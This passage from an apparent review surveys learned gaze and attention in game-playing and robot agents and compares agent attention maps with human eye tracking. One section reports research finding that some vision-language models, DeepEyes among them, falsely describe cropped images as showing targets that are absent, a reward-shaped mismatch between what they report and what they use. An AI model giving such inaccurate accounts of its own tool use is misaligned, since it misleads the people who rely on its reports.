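The random-gaze result suggests part of an explanation. If looking in the right place adds only about 50 points to a score of 590, the reward barely constrains the gaze, which may then drift into patterns that serve no purpose. *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization* (2021) suggests something similar for other environments, where it describes gaze trained on the task reward alone as more scattered than gaze with an objective of its own.

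The sliding patches might also contribute. In CarRacing, the inner patch is 40 pixels wide, so its centre can't come closer than 20 pixels to the edge. A point 5 pixels from the left edge therefore gives the same glimpse as one 20 pixels away. The map plots the point the agent chose, even when the glimpse was centred elsewhere, and training doesn't favour one such point over another because they give the same glimpse. Nobody has checked whether this accounts for the borders.

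Some other agents also hardly move their gaze. Göransson and Krueger (2023), in *Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor*, trained Atari agents with several kinds of movable retina and report the results for Breakout in detail. Their frames were 80 × 80 pixels, and most of their retinas were 70 × 70 at their widest, or 77% of the frame. The gaze stayed mostly in the middle of the lower half of the screen. Göransson and Krueger attribute this to the size of the retina, since the agent could see most of the screen without moving it.

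Göransson and Krueger also found that a wide view mattered more than a sharp one. An agent that saw a 70 × 70 area at half resolution, or 1,225 pixels, learned faster and scored higher than one that saw a 50 × 50 area at full resolution, or 2,500 pixels. Filling in the rest of the screen with a 5 × 5 thumbnail added at most 16 numbers to the input but noticeably sped up learning. They think the thumbnail showed the agent where the remaining bricks were. If so, a very blurry view of areas far outside the centre of gaze was influencing the agent's play, and a map of gaze points would not show this.

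Removing the blurry surroundings makes the gaze more informative. Gilmour and colleagues' Pong agent saw nothing outside its chosen third of the screen, and it had no recurrent memory, only the last four frames. When it could choose between the left, middle and right thirds, it looked at the right, where its own paddle is, 54% of the time, the left 27% and the middle 19%. Just before it won a point, it followed the ball across the screen and then returned to its own side.

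The agent's preference for looking right is much closer to what people expect of a Pong player than the near-central gaze is. It also deserves to be taken more seriously, because this agent had no blurry view of the surroundings and could see its own paddle only by looking at the right third of the screen. Still, Gilmour and colleagues suggest that the agent may look right either to see its own paddle or to guard against the opponent's shots, and counting its looks can't distinguish between these explanations.

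Counting looks also discards their order. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) warn that maps summed over time can hide fundamentally different ways of looking. Their Atari agent sometimes looked at an empty part of the screen while its character was elsewhere.

### Pong with and without a fovea

In *Foveal vision reduces neural resources in agent-based game learning*, Chen, Kunde and colleagues (2025) asked how much smaller a Pong agent's network can be if the agent has a fovea. Agents without a fovea receive the whole screen at a single resolution, while agents with one receive a coarser view of the whole screen plus a small movable window. The window is cut from a 40 × 40 version of the frame, so a fovea 12 pixels wide covers 9% of the area.

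They trained agents with 36 combinations of resolution, fovea size and number of recent frames. The win score is the agent's share of all points played:

| Whole-screen view | Fovea | Frames | Win score | Neurons | Connections | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | None | 4 | 43.2% | 4,900 | 708,000 | 6.3 million |
| 24 × 24 | None | 3 | 67.2% | 8,230 | 1,360,000 | 8.9 million |
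| 40 × 40 | None | 4 | 80.7% | 28,700 | 5,620,000 | 42.0 million |
| 16 × 16 | 12 × 12 | 1 | 61.4% | 3,440 | 786,000 | 2.1 million |
| 8 × 8 | 12 × 12 | 2 | 80.2% | 2,860 | 474,000 | 2.0 million |
| 16 × 16 | 12 × 12 | 2 | 82.4% | 6,320 | 937,000 | 3.8 million |

An agent with a fovea and a crude 8 × 8 view of the screen did about as well as the largest agent without a fovea, though it had a tenth of the neurons and used about a twentieth of the computation. Without a fovea, no agent with a 16 × 16 view won half the points, however many frames it received. These scores are modest for Pong, where Chen and colleagues credit the original DQN with 91%.

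The Catch agent had to optimise its vision and its decisions simultaneously in 2014, although Chen and colleagues describe their later work as the first in which an agent has to do so. Their agent learned in stages. They first trained the fovea with a separate reward for keeping the ball in the centre, then froze it and trained the paddle. The gaze is easy to interpret because the designers decided what it should follow, but for the same reason it doesn't show what the part of the agent that moves the paddle found useful.

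That part also receives the fovea's position and speed, which Chen and colleagues think serve as a kind of memory when the agent has only one frame. Since the fovea follows the ball, its position and speed roughly match the ball's. The agent could therefore play using these inputs and the coarse view of the paddles, with little use of the sharp image in the fovea. Blanking out that image but keeping the position and speed inputs would show how much the image contributes, but Chen and colleagues compared only scores and resources.

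## Training the gaze separately from the action

Chen and colleagues could reward their fovea for following the ball because they already knew that the ball mattered. In most tasks, nobody knows the right target in advance. The task reward can instead train the gaze along with the action, as in the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, but this often works poorly.

A glimpse can affect the score only by changing an action, and the effect may come many steps later. Learning where to look and learning how to act also depend on each other. The part of the agent that chooses actions can't use views it has rarely received, and the gaze gets no credit for a good view until that part can use it.

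Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, measured how hard it is to learn where to look from the task reward alone. Their agents played 26 Atari games, seeing one crop of an 84 × 84 frame at a time. A score of 1 matches a DQN agent that sees the whole frame and trains for the same one million steps. With a 50 × 50 crop, an agent that learned where to look from the task reward alone scored 0.42, hardly better than the 0.37 of an agent that looked at random. Adding an extra reward for the gaze raised the score to 0.81.

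An extra reward also changes what an observer can learn from the gaze. The gaze goes where that reward is high, so its path reflects the designers' choice of reward as well as what the agent needed to act.

### Rewarding surprise

In *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization*, Sahni and Isbell reward the gaze for finding things the agent failed to predict. Their agent sees a 21 × 21 window of an 84 × 84 frame, about 6% of it, and keeps an internal map of the rest. At each step it writes the new glimpse into the map, and a learned model then moves the mapped objects to where it predicts they will be next. Another network turns the map into a reconstruction of the full frame.

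They start from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $l$ is the gaze location, $s'$ the next full frame and $H$ the uncertainty (entropy), the aim is to maximise

$$I(l; s') = H(s') - H(s' \mid l).$$

The agent can't compute the first term, which would require trying every gaze location on the same frame. For the second, Sahni and Isbell treat the reconstruction $\tau$ as a prediction with normally distributed errors, so low uncertainty means a small squared error. They then argue that the way to keep the next reconstruction accurate is to look wherever the current one is most wrong. The gaze therefore receives the reward

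$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in I_t} (s_t^i - \tau_t^i)^2,$$

plus a small bonus for varied gaze. Here $I_t$ is the set of pixels under the window, and $s_t^i$ and $\tau_t^i$ are the true and reconstructed values of pixel $i$. For example, if the map places a one-pixel enemy one pixel away from its true position, two pixels are wrong by 1 each and the look earns 1. If the map was right, the look earns 0.

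Sahni and Isbell acknowledge that this is no longer the mutual information they started from. The argument also fails for anything random, such as a flickering light, because the prediction error stays high however often the agent looks, and looking doesn't help to predict the next frame. They note this weakness, known as the "noisy TV" problem, and leave it for later work.

The map and the gaze were trained on recorded play without rewards, then frozen. A separate policy then learned to reach a goal and avoid enemies using only the map. The table shows the average error of the reconstructed frames in a simple grid world and in PhysEnv, where objects move in more varied ways.

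| What controls the gaze | Grid world | PhysEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.0056 | 0.052 |
| Chance | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| Task reward | 0.0083 | 0.083 |
| Always on the agent's character | 0.0194 | 0.119 |

Gaze trained on the task reward produced a worse map than random gaze in both environments. In PhysEnv, the surprise-driven agent earned the most reward of the agents with a limited view, though less than an agent that saw everything. In the grid world, all the agents earned about the same reward, so the task evidently didn't require an accurate map.

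During training in the grid world, the gaze settled first on the walls, then on the agent's own character, then on the goal and finally on the enemies. It moved on from each kind of object once the map could predict it. At one point more than 70% of glimpses contained the character. Later the gaze found the character once and almost never returned to it, because the map could predict the character's position from the agent's own moves.

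The policy still received the agent's position through the map. Treating the gaze as a list of what the agent used would therefore miss this position, which the agent almost certainly needed to navigate. The gaze shows what the map could not yet predict, which may have little to do with the next move.

### Rewarding views that reveal the agent's own move

Shang and Ryoo call their method SUGARL (Sensorimotor Understanding Guided Active Reinforcement Learning). A separate network looks at two successive views, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and guesses which action $a_t$ the agent took between them. The gaze loses reward when the guess is poor:

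$$r_t^{\text{gaze}} = -\big(1 - p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\big).$$

If both views show the character stepping left, the network might give "left" a probability of 0.9, and the penalty is 0.1. If the character is out of view and six moves seem equally likely, the penalty is 0.83. The agent scales this penalty to the average task reward per step and adds it to the task reward. The total trains both the gaze and the action.

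The agent chooses among 16 positions for its crop and stitches the last few crops into one picture. The method also works with soft actor-critic, a different learning algorithm. These are the scores of that version, on the same scale as before:

| Size of view | With gaze reward | Without gaze reward | Random gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
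| 50 × 50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Shang and Ryoo also ran the fixed-gaze control missing from the work on Pong and Catch. In the DQN version, an agent that always looked at the centre or the bottom right did nearly as well as SUGARL with a 50 × 50 view, but fell well behind with smaller views. After short training, SUGARL with an added blurry 20 × 20 picture of the surroundings slightly outscored the agent that saw the full frame. After five million steps, the full-frame agent reached 4.1 on this scale, and agents with a limited view and no blurry surroundings learned more slowly.

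In the tank game Battle Zone, the gaze stayed on the gunsight and the area where enemies appear. In Boxing and Freeway, it roughly tracked the agent's character or another object of interest. These are sensible places to look, but the gaze reward would favour the player's own boxer even if the opponent's position decided every punch, because the boxer's movements reveal the agent's actions. The reward also depends partly on what a view shows after the move, when the agent has already made its choice. Shang and Ryoo list the focus on the agent as a limitation and suggest also rewarding predictions about other objects.

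In further tests on simulated robot arms, a movable camera gave the best scores at wiping a table, opening a door and fitting a nut. But at lifting and stacking blocks, a camera attached to the gripper scored more than twice as high as any learned gaze.

### Comparing better and worse outcomes

Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, train the gaze to pick out whatever distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The gaze is a single smooth spot of attention, a two-dimensional Gaussian laid over the network's feature map:

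$$G(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right).$$

The Gaussian has only five parameters. Two give the centre $\mu$, and three give the width, height and tilt through the matrix $\Sigma$. The agent multiplies each cell of the feature map by the Gaussian's value at that cell, so distant cells get small but nonzero weights.

During training, the method stores past feature maps with the return of the episode each came from, meaning the reward collected. For a given frame, the anchor, it finds the 16 most similar stored frames. It picks one whose return was higher than the anchor's and one whose return was lower. It then applies the current gaze to all three and computes the loss

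$$L = \max\big(0,\; D(z_a, z_+) - D(z_a, z_-) + \alpha\big),$$

where $z_a$, $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the weighted features of the anchor, the better frame and the worse frame, $D$ is a distance and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the gaze is on the background, where the distances are 0.30 to the better frame and 0.25 to the worse one. The loss is 0.15, which pushes the gaze elsewhere. If it moves to the gripper and the distances become 0.10 and 0.40, the loss is zero and the push stops.

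Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per task. In PokeCube, it reached a 50% success rate in 2.52 times fewer steps than an agent without attention. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the factor was 1.86, compared with 1.17 for the same Gaussian gaze trained only on the task. In LiftPegUpright, only the version with the contrast loss passed 50%. When the researchers scattered distracting objects around the block in PushT, the agent with a gaze trained without the contrast loss did worse than the agent without attention.

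Lee and colleagues' pictures show the Gaussian holding a steady, concentrated focus while an ordinary attention map spreads over several regions. But a single Gaussian can't split into several spots, and a further loss term keeps its width close to a preset target. The concentrated focus therefore comes largely from the design and is little evidence of how much of the scene the robot needed. They note that two-handed tasks may require more than one spot.

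The location of the gaze is more informative, since it marks features that correlated with success or failure among similar frames. But a feature can correlate with success without guiding the action. If a cube has already moved in the better frames, the gaze might settle on it because it shows progress. The method also needs returns that vary, and Lee and colleagues expect it to fail when nearly every attempt earns the same return.

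### Measuring what the action depends on

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, derive the gaze from interventions on the image. They start with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns by imitating human demonstrations, so its errors are measured against what the person did. Once it has learned a task, they freeze it and blur one region $S$ of the image $I_t$ at a time. The relevance of the region is the increase in the error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ of the predicted action:

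$$r_t(S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}\big(\mathcal{I}(I_t; S)\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(I_t),$$

where $\mathcal{I}(I_t; S)$ is the blurred image. If the error is 0.002 on the clean image, 0.010 with a socket blurred and 0.003 with a patch of table blurred, the socket's relevance is 0.008 and the table's is 0.001. A small network called the gaze head learns to predict these differences from the clean image. The researchers then train the robot's policy further, with a penalty for attention that departs from the gaze head's prediction.

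They tested the result on four high-precision tasks, such as pushing a 4.6 mm hose into a 5 mm opening. Annotators marked the relevant regions on 200 frames from each camera view. The original policy placed 16.3% of its attention inside these regions, the gaze head 40.3% and the retrained policy 35.7%. Over 200 trials, the success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the gaze head on the action error alone, without the interventions, and the gaze became almost uniform. They explain that a policy that has already learned the task makes only small errors, which vary too little with the image to train the gaze head. Training the policy to match this gaze then reduced its success on two tasks to 37.5%, compared with 92.5% for the full method.

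This gaze is closely related to the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues, but here the policy is then trained to agree with it. The finished robot still receives every camera image in full, so the gaze is not a bottleneck. Its scores measure loss of accuracy rather than change in behaviour, so a region might score near zero if blurring it led to a different but equally good movement. Zhu and colleagues describe the scores as estimates of relevance, not strong causal effects, since a blurred image may confuse a policy that never saw one in training. The scores also inherit the biases of the original policy, so if it relied on a misleading cue, the gaze would point to that cue.

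### An eye that looks for an arm

Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, built a mechanical eyeball that swivels beside a robot arm. Nobody shows the eye where to look. It learns by helping the arm, in a loop that runs on recordings:

1. People operate the arm by remote control while a 360° camera films the scene.
2. Software replays the recording and cuts out the view the eye would have had in any direction it chooses.
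3. The arm's policy learns to predict the person's next movements from those views.
4. The eye's policy receives a higher reward the more accurate the arm's prediction is.

The reward is $-d_F(\hat{P}_t, P_t)$, where $\hat{P}_t$ is the predicted path of the robot's hand and $P_t$ is the demonstrated path. The Fréchet distance $d_F$ is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back. If the two paths run parallel and 4 cm apart, $d_F$ is 4 cm.

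When the robot put a towel in a bucket, its eye looked at the towel until the arm had grasped it, then switched to the bucket. If the next object was out of sight, the eye swept back and forth to find it. When someone moved the target, the eye followed it independently of the arm. Most of the robots had first practised finding objects for a separate reward, but long searches also emerged without this practice. Success on the towel task was 72% with practice and 62% without, a difference within the margin of error.

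Kerr and colleagues compared the eye with ordinary cameras, using the same demonstrations:

| Test | Movable eye | Fixed camera | Wrist camera | Fixed and wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an eraser on a shelf | 60% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Same, with the shelf moved after the grasp | 100% | | 10% | 40% |
| Reach a slowly moving stop button (error) | 4.0 cm | 7.8 cm | 5.3 cm | 7.1 cm |

The wrist camera was better when the object was in view from the start, but it couldn't search for a shelf that had moved.

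In one kind of failure, the eye sometimes looked left and found no towel, and the arm then grasped at an average position on the right without the eye checking it. The glimpse did affect the action, because the empty table on the left implied that the towel was somewhere else. But an observer who assumed that the robot reaches for what it looks at would have predicted the wrong action.

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) splits the gaze into two parts and replaces the eyeball with a fixed stereo camera, from which software cuts out two movable views. A low-level gaze policy learns to centre any named object. Its reward is the negative of the distance between its gaze point and the object. A target selector chooses which object to name from a short list written for the task. The selector's reward still depends on the arm's accuracy, but its only input is the pose of the robot's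 arms.

Across seven real tasks, the system succeeded in about 67% of trials, compared with 27% for a policy that received the same stereo images without gaze and 52% for one with a head camera and wrist cameras. With distracting objects on the table, it grasped the right wrench first in 20 of 25 trials, while the policy with wrist cameras did so in 10. Hari and colleagues report that the arm reached for the correct object when the gaze was on it and mostly missed when the gaze was elsewhere. This is better evidence that the action depends on the gaze than an image showing the gaze on a sensible target, though a single underlying error might cause both the wrong gaze and the wrong reach.

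The selector's choices are unusually easy to interpret because each is an object's name, such as "marker cap". In simulation, every policy's gaze went to the first object the robot had to grasp. In two of the tasks, however, it stayed on that object while the robot carried it to its destination. In a real task with a marker, the gaze sometimes rested on a pencil pouch that had always been roughly straight ahead in the demonstrations, and Hari and colleagues think the robot used the pouch as an anchor.

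This makes sense because the arm plans its movements in coordinates centred on the direction of gaze, so the gaze sets the frame of reference as well as the view. In simulation, switching to fixed coordinates eliminated the benefit of gaze, while removing the sharp central view made no difference. On the real robot, removing the sharp view reduced performance by 20 percentage points. The robot may therefore look at an object to see it in detail or to measure positions from it, and the gaze looks the same in both cases.

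### Five explanations for the same look

Suppose a robot's gaze rests on a cup. What an observer may infer depends on how the gaze was trained:

| Signal that trains the gaze | Likely reason for looking at the cup | How the cup could still be irrelevant to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The internal map predicted it badly | It moves unpredictably but has no part in the task |
| Visibility of the agent's own move | The robot's movements show there | The gripper beside it is the real attraction |
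| Contrast between outcomes | It looks different in better and worse attempts | It shows progress but does not guide the movement |
| Increase in action error | Blurring it made the original policy less accurate | The blur itself confused the policy |
| Accuracy of the arm | Looking at it helped the arm match the demonstration | It serves only as a fixed point to measure from |

The increase in action error most directly supports the claim that the policy uses what the gaze looks at, because it comes from changing the image and measuring the effect. Surprise supports the claim least, because a gaze trained on surprise learns without any knowledge of the task. In SUGARL and *Gaze on the Prize*, the task reward also shapes the gaze, and the finished gaze path doesn't show whether a given look came from that reward or from the separate gaze signal.

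### Crops as glimpses on record

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, now learn to take glimpses too. *DeepEyes* (2025) describes one that learned through reinforcement learning to crop and enlarge parts of an image while reasoning. The transcript records each crop and what the model wrote before and after it, which seems useful to an observer. However, the model also keeps the whole image in its input, so a crop excludes nothing and the model can answer without using it.

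Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether such models use the content of their crops. After a model's first crop request, they replaced the result with either a correct crop of the target object or a random crop without it, and checked whether the model's response then described the target as visible.

| Model | Denied a target that was there | Claimed a target that was not there |
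|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible almost regardless of what the crop contained. It did so even for 94.1% of its own crops that missed the target, so the swap did not cause the error. CodeV had the opposite fault, although its training had explicitly rewarded cropping the right region. Such a reward evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses the crop's contents.

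This test concerns what the models wrote about the crop. To see whether their answers depended on cropping, Zhao and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the tool. DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV cropped on more than 94% of questions, but cropping raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. When the researchers repeated the training of DeepEyes, its accuracy without cropping on one benchmark rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that the model learned to answer from the whole image, so the reward didn't discourage it from ignoring the crop. *ViRA* (2026) likewise points out that rewards based on the final answer can't distinguish an answer read from the image from one based on prior expectations.

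Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, reached a similar conclusion by tracking two models through training. They attributed only 30% of the total change in accuracy to the tool in one model and 22% in the other. The rest also appeared when the models answered without the tool. They examined 99 persistent errors that one model made after cropping, and in 37 of them the crop showed enough to answer correctly.

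Some crops do affect the answer. Ma and colleagues collected 269 cases in which cropping corrected a wrong answer, and had two PhD students and another AI model judge whether the crop made sense. All three agreed that it did in 93% of cases for the model that had used the tool before and 63% for the other model. *CropVLM* (2025) trains a separate network to choose crops for a model that answers questions, much as the robot's eye learns to help its arm. The paper's examples include crops that led the answering model away from the right answer.

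FaithTwI, the last model in the table, is Zhao and colleagues' attempt at a remedy. They select training questions for which a correct crop $V^+$ improves the current model's accuracy on question $q$ about image $I$ by at least a set amount:

$$\text{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \geq \delta.$$

They also show the model 1,000 worked examples beforehand, including some where the first crop misses and the model has to look again. These examples seem to do more to prevent false claims about the crop than the selection and a related reward do. Removing the examples raised the rate of false claims from 2.2% to 96.3%, while removing the selection and the reward raised it only to 7.4%. On a benchmark of very large images, the finished model answered 77.3% of questions correctly with the tool and 71.5% without it, so at least some of its answers depended on cropping.

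## How agents' attention compares with human gaze

Researchers usually judge whether an attention map makes sense by looking at it and deciding whether a good player would watch the same things. With eye tracking, they can instead record where people look while playing a game and calculate how closely an agent's map matches.

Human gaze is an appealing comparison because people can't see a whole screen sharply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put the sharp part of human vision at the central one or two degrees, about the width of a finger at arm's length. Players must look directly at anything they need to see in detail, and in a demanding game they have little time for wasted looks. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020), in *Atari-HEAD*, go further and describe gaze as a good indicator of why a player made a decision.

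### The Atari-HEAD recordings

Most comparisons between Atari agents and people use the Atari-HEAD dataset. It contains 117 hours of play by four amateurs across 20 games, with about 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. The screen took up 44.6 × 28.5 degrees of the player's view, so a circle two degrees across covers about 0.25% of the screen. The eye tracker's average error was 0.40 degrees, or about three Atari pixels.

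Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, and people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. The game therefore advances at least 15 frames before a player responds, and a recording would pair the action with a later frame than the one that prompted it. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues paused the game on every frame until the player acted. If the player held a key down, the game ran at 20 frames per second. In Frostbite, one easy decision took 217 milliseconds and a single look, while a harder one took 1,158 milliseconds and several looks. Players matched or beat world records in eight games under these conditions. Because they had time to think, their gaze may differ from that of people playing at full speed.

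To test whether gaze helps explain actions, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict what the players did. They then gave it a second copy of the frame, masked to emphasise where a person would probably look. On average, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, and the network's scores when it played the games itself rose by 115%. However, the mask came from a network that received four frames, while the original predictor received one, so some of the improvement may come from information about movement.

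### Three ways to score a match

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how bright the agent's map is at the points where people looked. If $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map, and $f_i$ is the number of looks at that pixel, then

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, \hat{s}_i}{\sum_i f_i}, \qquad \hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

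A map unrelated to gaze has an NSS of about 0. Suppose a Breakout frame has ten cells, and the agent's map is 5 at the ball, 5 at the paddle and 0 elsewhere. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the 5s normalize to 2 and the 0s to −0.5. If the player looks at the ball three times and at a brick once, the NSS is $(2 + 2 + 2 - 0.5)/4 \approx 1.38$.

A map that highlighted only the ball would score 2.17. The agent loses points for attending to the paddle. A human player also has to know where the paddle is, but may not need to look at it.

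Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions, after blurring the gaze points into smooth spots:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, s) = \sum_i \bar{f}_i \log \frac{\bar{f}_i}{\bar{s}_i}.$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the human distribution and $\bar{s}$ is the agent's. Identical maps score 0, and higher scores mean a worse match. KL divergence mainly measures what the agent missed. If a spot holds half of the human gaze but 1% of the agent's map, it adds $0.5 \ln 50 \approx 2$ to the total. If those shares are swapped, the spot itself adds almost nothing, though the agent then has less weight left for the places where people did look.

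The third measure, shuffled AUC (area under the curve), corrects for people's habit of looking at certain parts of the screen, especially the middle. Take a point $x$ where someone looked in this frame, and a point $y$ where someone looked in a different frame. The score is the probability that the agent's map is brighter at $x$, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{sAUC} = P(s_x > s_y) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_x = s_y).$$

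On the shuffled AUC metric, chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) notes that a map that is always bright in the centre scores only at chance. The metric therefore gives no credit for central bias alone, which matters for agents like the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, whose gaze stayed near the centre of the screen in both Pong and Space Invaders.

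### Free-Lunch Saliency

Nikulin and colleagues used all three measures to evaluate agents with built-in attention. They took the convolutional network from the original DQN, trained it with PPO and inserted an attention module after the last convolutional layer. The module gives each cell of the feature map a raw score $x$ and multiplies the cell's content by

$$w = \log(1 + e^{x}).$$

No cell is ever fully blocked, as in Pham and Cangelosi's design, because this weight is always positive. The weights also don't have to sum to 1, so one cell can become brighter without any other becoming darker. The module is therefore a weak bottleneck. When Nikulin and colleagues made the cells compete by dividing each weight by the total, the score fell in five of six games. In Ms Pacman, it fell from 5,421 to 3,409.

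To draw the map, they shade each cell's whole receptive field according to the cell's weight. The map is coarse because each field is 36 pixels wide in an 84-pixel frame. They also built a sharper variant with much smaller receptive fields, but it has so many cells that they had to add the weighted cells together to fit the network into memory, which discards the cells' locations.

They trained five agents of each design on each game, for 50 million steps, and tested every agent 8,192 times:

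| Game | No attention | Attention module | Attention module, cells summed | Sharper variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The attention module lowered scores little or not at all, which is the "free lunch" of the title. Its apparent lead in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation was 13,230. The sharper variant scored lower than the ordinary agent in every game but Ms Pacman. The column for summed cells suggests that most of this loss comes from discarding locations. Mott and colleagues had addressed this problem by attaching position numbers to each cell, but Nikulin and colleagues did not try this.

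They then ran the agents on recorded frames from Atari-HEAD, which covers all of these games except Beam Rider. For comparison, they included a version of Sorokin and colleagues' soft-attention agent without its memory:

| Game | NSS: module | NSS: sharper | NSS: Sorokin-style | sAUC: module | sAUC: sharper | sAUC: Sorokin-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
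| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Ms Pacman | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | −0.23 | 1.90 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Several of these scores are at or below chance, so Nikulin and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that all the models beat chance. They are right that no model is clearly best.

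The measures also disagree, which *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) describes as a common problem. In Ms Pacman, the sharper variant scores worse than chance on NSS but better than chance on shuffled AUC. In Enduro, the module's NSS is high but its shuffled AUC is only 0.53. The most likely explanation is that its map highlights places where people look in nearly every frame, such as the road ahead, but hardly follows their gaze from moment to moment.

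Agents whose attention maps were more human-like didn't necessarily play better. In Space Invaders, the Sorokin-style agent matched human gaze best by both measures but scored 2,096, less than a quarter of the module's average.

### Resemblance and skill

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, did find a link between an agent's skill and how closely its attention resembles human gaze. Their agents had no attention bottleneck. The researchers computed saliency maps after training, using the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, so the results concern what the agents are sensitive to and don't test built-in attention.

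The study trained PPO agents on six games and took 100 frames per game from the agents' own play. No person had played those frames, so a network trained on Atari-HEAD predicted where people would have looked. On held-out frames from human play, its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56.

The correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it, so more than half of the final correlation was present before the agents had learned anything. Guo and colleagues explain that even an untrained network responds to visually striking features. Maps from agents trained from different random starting points correlated with one another at 0.924, far more closely than they did with predicted human gaze.

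As training went on, the agents' attention became more like human gaze and their game scores rose, with an average correlation of 0.813 between the two. This is weaker evidence than the high correlation suggests, because almost anything that improves with training will correlate with the score. A comparison of agents trained with six other algorithms is more convincing, because they had all finished training. Among these agents, the correlation between similarity to human gaze and score averaged 0.631 across five games.

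Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to distant rewards. Attention was most human-like at 0.9, where a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. In Breakout, the agent attended mainly to the ball at this setting. At 0.9999 it attended to the display of remaining lives, and at the usual 0.99 it attended to both. People rarely look at such displays because they can remember what they show between occasional checks.

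The more human-like discount factor improved the score by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms Pacman, but 0.99 was still best in most games. The discount factor also affects how to interpret an agent's attention map. If the far-sighted Breakout agent does respond to the number of lives, its map is correct, and it resembles human gaze less because the agent is pursuing a different objective.

To see whether the comparison could explain agents' mistakes, the researchers collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less human-like in these frames than usual, and in one example the agent failed to attend to an enemy. In Ms Pacman and Seaquest, attention was more human-like than usual. One Ms Pacman agent ran into a ghost even though it was attending to both the ghost and its own character, as a person would.

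Guo and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a failure of perception and the second as a failure of decision-making. This distinction is useful, but it holds only if an agent that is sensitive to a ghost has also perceived it correctly. The map can't show whether the network got the ghost's direction wrong or confused the ghost with something harmless.

They found a similar split in late-game frames that only human players had reached. The agent's attention resembled human gaze less in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear. In one frame of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent attended to a familiar ladder and missed a new enemy. Its attention resembled human gaze more in Seaquest and Ms Pacman, where familiar objects only become faster and more numerous. In Breakout, the correlation fell but KL divergence hardly changed, perhaps because the agent still attended to the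 ball and paddle while the layout of bricks was unfamiliar. The researchers say they would need more controlled experiments to confirm these explanations.

### The order of looks

All of these measures compare maps, which don't show the order in which people look at things. Lorenz and colleagues compared both maps and order for an agent with a movable retina in three Atari games. Early in play, the agent's summed gaze closely resembled human gaze, but the order of its looks did not. In Seaquest, the agent scored 20 points, or 68 when it could pause the game, compared with 156 for a non-expert human.

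Hassler and colleagues analysed such sequences in more detail for their model, which recognises photographs rather than playing games, and compared them with recordings of people viewing photographs. Like people, the model moved its gaze horizontally and vertically more than diagonally, and often reversed direction. It also avoided returning to a place it had just looked at, a human tendency known as inhibition of return, although the researchers had not designed it to.

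Other statistics didn't match those of human gaze. The model made longer jumps, had a weaker preference for the centre, and lacked the human pattern of making a long jump to a new region and then exploring it with short ones.

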